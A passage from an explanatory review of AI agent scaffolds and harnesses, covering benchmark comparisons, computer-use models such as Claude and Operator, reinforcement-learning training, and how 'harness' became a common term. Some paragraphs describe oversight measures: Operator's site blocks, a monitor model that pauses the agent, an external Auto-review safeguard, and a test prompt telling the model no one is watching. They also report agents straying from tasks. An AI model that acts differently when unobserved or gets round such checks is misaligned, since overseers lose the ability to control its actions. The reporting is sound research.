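The smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that no longer existed. The largest did better with bash on Verified, at less than half the cost. (Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, and only the smallest model's change there was statistically significant.)

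Mistral's result complicates ranking models with a single fixed scaffold. It scored 3 points above the largest Nemotron on Verified with all the tools, but 24 points below it with bash alone, where about a third of its runs ended without editing any file. A bash-only ranking fairly compares how well models work in bash, but their order may differ from the one their users would see.

Fan and colleagues also varied how much text the model could take in at once. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, shortening or summarising the history raised scores on Verified by 35.7 points on average, mostly because runs no longer ended when they reached the limit. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar effect with a limit of about 20,000 tokens. Shortening old results and responding to stalled work raised the number of tasks solved from 43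 to 72 of 169.

The choice of scaffold can also affect longer work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Four models completed no more chains in any of three more elaborate scaffolds (OpenAI's Codex CLI, OpenHands and Pi) than in mini-SWE-agent, and often completed fewer.

### Why the findings differ

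Part of the disagreement comes from small samples. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference four times in five. A comparison on 50 tasks can therefore easily miss a real effect, and chance can also produce a false one. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses Liu and Han tested scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set. In a repeat run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have looked significant if that had been the only run.

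Time and token limits also affect results, as does the way researchers score runs that reach them. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those had a correct patch. Anthropic's harness reached it once. If Arjmandi had counted every timeout as a failure, as an early plan specified, deepagents would have dropped from 50% to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by more than 5 points.

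In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. A limit on the length of a single response probably caused much of the gap. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not.

The choice of tasks can shrink or magnify a scaffold's measured effect. When agents score near 100%, there is little room for a difference. In a chain of requests, small differences can add up. An agent that gets each request right 98% of the time has a 67% chance of getting 20 in a row right, while at 95% the chance is 36%. BOBA's chains are more forgiving because an agent can repair earlier mistakes, but a scaffold that causes a few extra errors per hundred requests could still make the agent fail many chains.

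These studies suggest that well-made scaffolds usually score within a few points of each other when the model is capable and the limits are generous. The exceptions tend to involve particular pairings of model and scaffold, and they also occur outside programming. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared two harnesses on accounting work and found an average change of 1.2 points across eight models. Only Grok-4.5's gain of 7.5 points remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

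### Consequences for capability evaluations

OpenAI's warning from 2024 still holds, but the error is probably smaller now. GPT-4's lowest score came from a retrieval scaffold with no loop, and any serious evaluation now uses a loop. For the strongest models, a simple loop with a shell probably scores within a few points of the popular alternatives on tasks like these.

The whole-scaffold comparisons don't establish the most a model can do, because they mostly used ready-made, general-purpose scaffolds, and someone with a particular goal could spend months building a better one. An evaluator also can't know in advance whether a new model will be one of the exceptions. A low score in one scaffold is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the transcripts show failed tool calls or responses cut off at a limit. Trying a second scaffold and repeating the runs would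 catch many of these cases.

Outside help can also be feedback instead of code. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their last request had failed verification, and gave them one chance to repair it, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. A user who tries out each feature before asking for the next could give the same help, so a test that gives the agent no feedback may understate what the agent and user can do together.

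## Models trained to act and the spread of "harness", 2024 to 2026

SWE-agent's designers built an interface to suit the model without changing its weights. From late 2024, AI companies also trained models to use software made for people. Over the next two years, "harness" became a common name for the code around the model.

### Claude computer use

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The developer's code sends the model a task and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The code carries out the action, takes another screenshot and sends it back. This is the same loop that ReAct used, with screenshots as the observations.

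To click a button, the model has to work out how many pixels across and down the screen the button is. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that models often struggle with this kind of counting, so the company trained Claude to count pixels accurately. The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Anthropic was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

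The first version was slow and made many mistakes. Because Claude saw a series of still images, it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. It could not yet drag or zoom. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

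Anthropic tested Claude on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as LibreOffice and the email program Thunderbird. A typical task takes a person about two minutes, and a script checks the result. Claude completed 14.9% from screenshots alone, while the next-best screenshot-only system completed less than 8%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the score rose to 22.0% when Claude could take more steps. The step limit is a setting in the scaffold, so the score rose by almost half without a change to the model.

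### OpenAI's Operator

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combines GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). The model reasons in text before each action, using current and earlier screenshots. It completed 38.1% of OSWorld tasks, while people completed 72.4%.

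OpenAI also ran a few everyday tasks ten times each. The model added a shopping list to the planning app Todoist every time. It found a suitable London concert hall three times, but eight times when the prompt gave exact hours and suggested using the site's filters. It succeeded four times in an online HTML editor. OpenAI attributed the failures there partly to inexact text editing and partly to a type of interface that was rare in the model's training.

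### A general interface or a special one

Anthropic wrote that developers had so far "made tools fit the model" and could now "make the model fit the tools". An agent-computer interface like SWE-agent's suits one kind of work. Its edit command, for example, doesn't help with booking a concert hall. A model that uses a screen, mouse and keyboard can work with almost any program, but it has to find things in a screenshot that a command could return as exact text, and it may need many clicks to do the work of one command.

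On WebArena, which uses imitations of common kinds of websites, OpenAI's model scored 58.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier agent built for web browsing. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, both figures were 87%. The general interface had roughly caught up with those built for browsing, though the agents used different models.

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of interface using the same model. GPT-4o completed 11.2% of OSWorld with mouse and keyboard alone, and 26.2% when it could also call functions the researchers had added for controlling the programs directly. On office tasks, its score rose from 6.2% to 27.9%. A special interface still helped GPT-4o a great deal, as SWE-agent's had helped GPT-4 Turbo.

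Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents still mostly avoid the graphical interface and use a lot of computation working around clicks. That may be true when agents have a choice, but strong models can now manage short tasks using only the graphical interface. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a revised version of OSWorld, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with no coding actions and no text description of the screen's contents.

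### OSWorld in late 2026

The best agent on that leaderboard in August 2026 scored 90.2%, well above the 72.4% that people scored on the original OSWorld. This score is weak evidence of how well agents handle longer work.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank account. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the benchmark's tasks, although it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. With partial credit for the parts of each task done correctly, it scored 54.8% on *OSWorld 2.0*.

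Scores have risen since that test in June. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev listed these results in late November:

| System | Partial score | Tasks fully completed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not reported | OpenAI, on the tasks that work offline |
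| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |

The order is unreliable because the tasks and grading differed, and the list does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, every system with a reported figure failed to finish most of its tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes agents' failures mainly to poor management of the whole task rather than poor mouse control. Agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed instead of asking, and skipped checks. They spent under 7% of their budget finding and repairing their own errors. But Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found that click mistakes were also an important cause of failure.

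The scaffold still has some effect here. Opus 4.8's full completion rate on *OSWorld 2.0* rose from 18.5% to 20.6%, or about two tasks, when it could send its actions in batches. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, but its partial score hardly changed.

### How a model learns to act

Anthropic and OpenAI have published few details of how they trained these models. ComputerRL describes this kind of training much more fully. Often called agentic post-training, it starts with a model that can already read and write and gives it practice at multi-step tasks.

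Lai and colleagues first collected tasks, each with a program to check whether the agent had succeeded. They had several existing models attempt the tasks and trained their own model to imitate the successful runs. For tasks that no model could solve alone, they picked a model at random for each step, because the models had different strengths.

Then came reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

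1. The system sets up a task on a virtual Ubuntu desktop. Thousands of these desktops can run at once.
2. The model attempts the task several times through a scaffold, which carries out its actions and returns the results. The record of one complete attempt is a rollout.
3. The checking program decides whether each attempt succeeded. In a successful rollout, every correctly formatted action that contributed to the solution earns a reward of 1. All other actions earn 0.
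4. The training program changes the model's weights so that actions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The average in the last step is over all actions in all attempts at the same task. If *r* is an action's reward and *R* is the set of all those rewards, the action's "advantage" is

*A* = (*r* − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes four attempts of ten actions each, and only one attempt succeeds, with all ten of its actions earning 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each action in the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. The training program also limits how far one update can move the model.

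If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about which actions were better. This is a good reason to start with imitation, so that the model succeeds at least occasionally. The method is also crude because a sensible action in a failed attempt gets no reward, even if the mistake came ten steps later.

After a few hundred updates, the model's actions became less varied and its progress stalled. Lai and colleagues then trained it to imitate a varied selection of its own earlier successes, which made it explore more, and ran reinforcement learning again. They measured the effect of each stage on the open model Qwen2.5-14B:

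| Stage of training | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% |
| After imitation | 31.9% |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| After imitating its own successes | 41.5% |
| After the second reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

Training tripled the score. A version based on an even smaller 9-billion-parameter model scored 48.1%, higher than the 42.9% that Lai and colleagues list for a later version of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent.

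The same method can work for coding agents. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench already supply the environments, the tasks and the tests that would determine the reward, so a similar collection can be used for training as well as testing.

Someone has to build office tasks before models can be trained or evaluated on them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* that it was partnering with Ironclad, a maker of contract software, to turn real contracting workflows into such tasks.

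### From the scaffold into the weights

Training can teach a model behavior that a scaffold would otherwise have to enforce. SWE-agent checked the format of each reply and prompted the model again if the format was wrong. ComputerRL gives badly formatted actions no reward, so the model learns to avoid them. A scaffold can still check the format, but it should have to correct the model less often.

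OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask the user before it finalised an order or sent an email. A developer could instead write the scaffold to hold each order until the user approves it, and that rule would be easier to switch off than trained behaviour. One of the OSWorld prompts that OpenAI published gives the model full authority to act and includes the sentence "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation," presumably because the model would otherwise have stopped to ask.

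OpenAI combined training with other safeguards in Operator. The code blocked certain websites, a second model paused the agent if it detected suspicious content, and users had to watch while the agent worked on sensitive sites such as email.

Later figures suggest that safer behaviour can come largely from the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an internal test of unsafe behaviour during computer use, where lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with Auto-review, a safeguard outside the model that can deny its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% on its own and 1.8% with the safeguard. The newer model did better without the safeguard than the older one did with it. However, OpenAI selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, and if it picked tasks that older models had failed, the comparison would favour the newer model.

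Training could also tie a model to a particular scaffold. The training rollouts contain that scaffold's instructions, tool names and formats, and the updates reinforce whatever behavior works with them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out that a developer can fix a bad prompt in a finished product by editing it, but a bad prompt during training can mean training the model again.

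It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the smallest Nemotron model called tools that were missing, which looks like a habit from training. But Arjmandi found no clear advantage for models in their own companies' harnesses. ComputerRL doesn't settle the question, because it tested the effect of the added functions on GPT-4o rather than on the model trained to use them.

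### How "harness" spread

In August 2024, OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified used "scaffold" for the code around an agent and "harness" for the code that graded its work. Later that year, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model blurred this distinction by using both words for agents' tools.

The newer meaning of "harness" spread with Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In September, Anthropic gave its kit for building on Claude Code a new name, the Claude Agent SDK, and called the software that powers Claude Code an "agent harness". It then published advice on harnesses for long-running agents, which need to leave notes for the next session because their work does not fit in one context window. In early 2026, OpenAI published "Harness engineering", an account of building software with its coding agent, Codex.

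By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI described "the Codex harness" as something it could update separately from the model. It released the new model with a faster harness and reported that the two together completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure does not show how much of the speedup came from each.

"Harness" may suit a finished product better than "scaffold", which suggests temporary support. De Macedo develops at length the comparison with a horse, which needs its harness for as long as it pulls the cart. There is little evidence that people changed words for this reason, and the change did not make the meaning clearer. After ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a co-writer of Hugging Face's glossary publicly asked what "harness" and "scaffold" meant, having heard many conflicting explanations there.

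### What counts as the harness

The broadest common definition of a harness is everything except the model. Hugging Face gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and cites posts by Trivedy and Will Brown. It also quotes Claude Code's documentation, which calls the product "the agentic harness around Claude".

Hugging Face prefers to divide this layer into a scaffold and a harness. The scaffold is what the model works from, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the reply format. The harness is the code that calls the model, executes its tool calls and determines when to stop. The division is useful in training, where a team might keep the same instructions but change the code that runs thousands of attempts.

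De Macedo instead sets four conditions that a system must meet while it is working on a task:

- It runs a loop in which the model's next step depends on what it has just observed.
- Its tools let the model change something outside itself, such as a file.
- It chooses what to keep in the model's context according to the content, not just the length.
- It has at least one control, such as a spending limit or an automatic test, that works whether or not the model cooperates.

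In its account of harness engineering, OpenAI uses "harness" more broadly, to also include the code repository where the agent works and the documentation, tests and rules that engineers put there to guide it.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. Claude Code sends Claude a system prompt and a list of tools, runs the commands Claude requests, shortens the history when it gets too long, and asks the programmer before doing anything destructive. The programmer's project contains tests and a page of instructions for agents.

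Under the broad definition, everything in Claude Code is part of the harness. Hugging Face would call the system prompt and tool list the scaffold, and would use "harness" for the code that runs the commands. The shortened history is harder to place, because the glossary puts context management in the scaffold but also describes the harness as managing context during a run. The project's tests are not part of Claude Code, but they belong to the harness in OpenAI's wider sense. If better tests help the agent fix more bugs, OpenAI could call that a better harness, while Hugging Face would probably call it a better environment.

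De Macedo counts Claude Code as a harness because it meets all four conditions. If someone removed the confirmations and every other independent control, it would no longer qualify, though it would still be a harness under the broad definition.

The condition about context causes more trouble. De Macedo classifies SWE-agent as a harness because it manages what the model sees of the project, yet SWE-agent shortens the history without regard to what the old output contains. mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history, so it appears to fail the condition. De Macedo calls such a system a "naive wrapper", brittle on long tasks. But mini-SWE-agent scored about as well as Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests, and SWE-bench's maintainers rely on it. A definition that excludes it may describe good design for long tasks, but it does not match how researchers use the word "harness".
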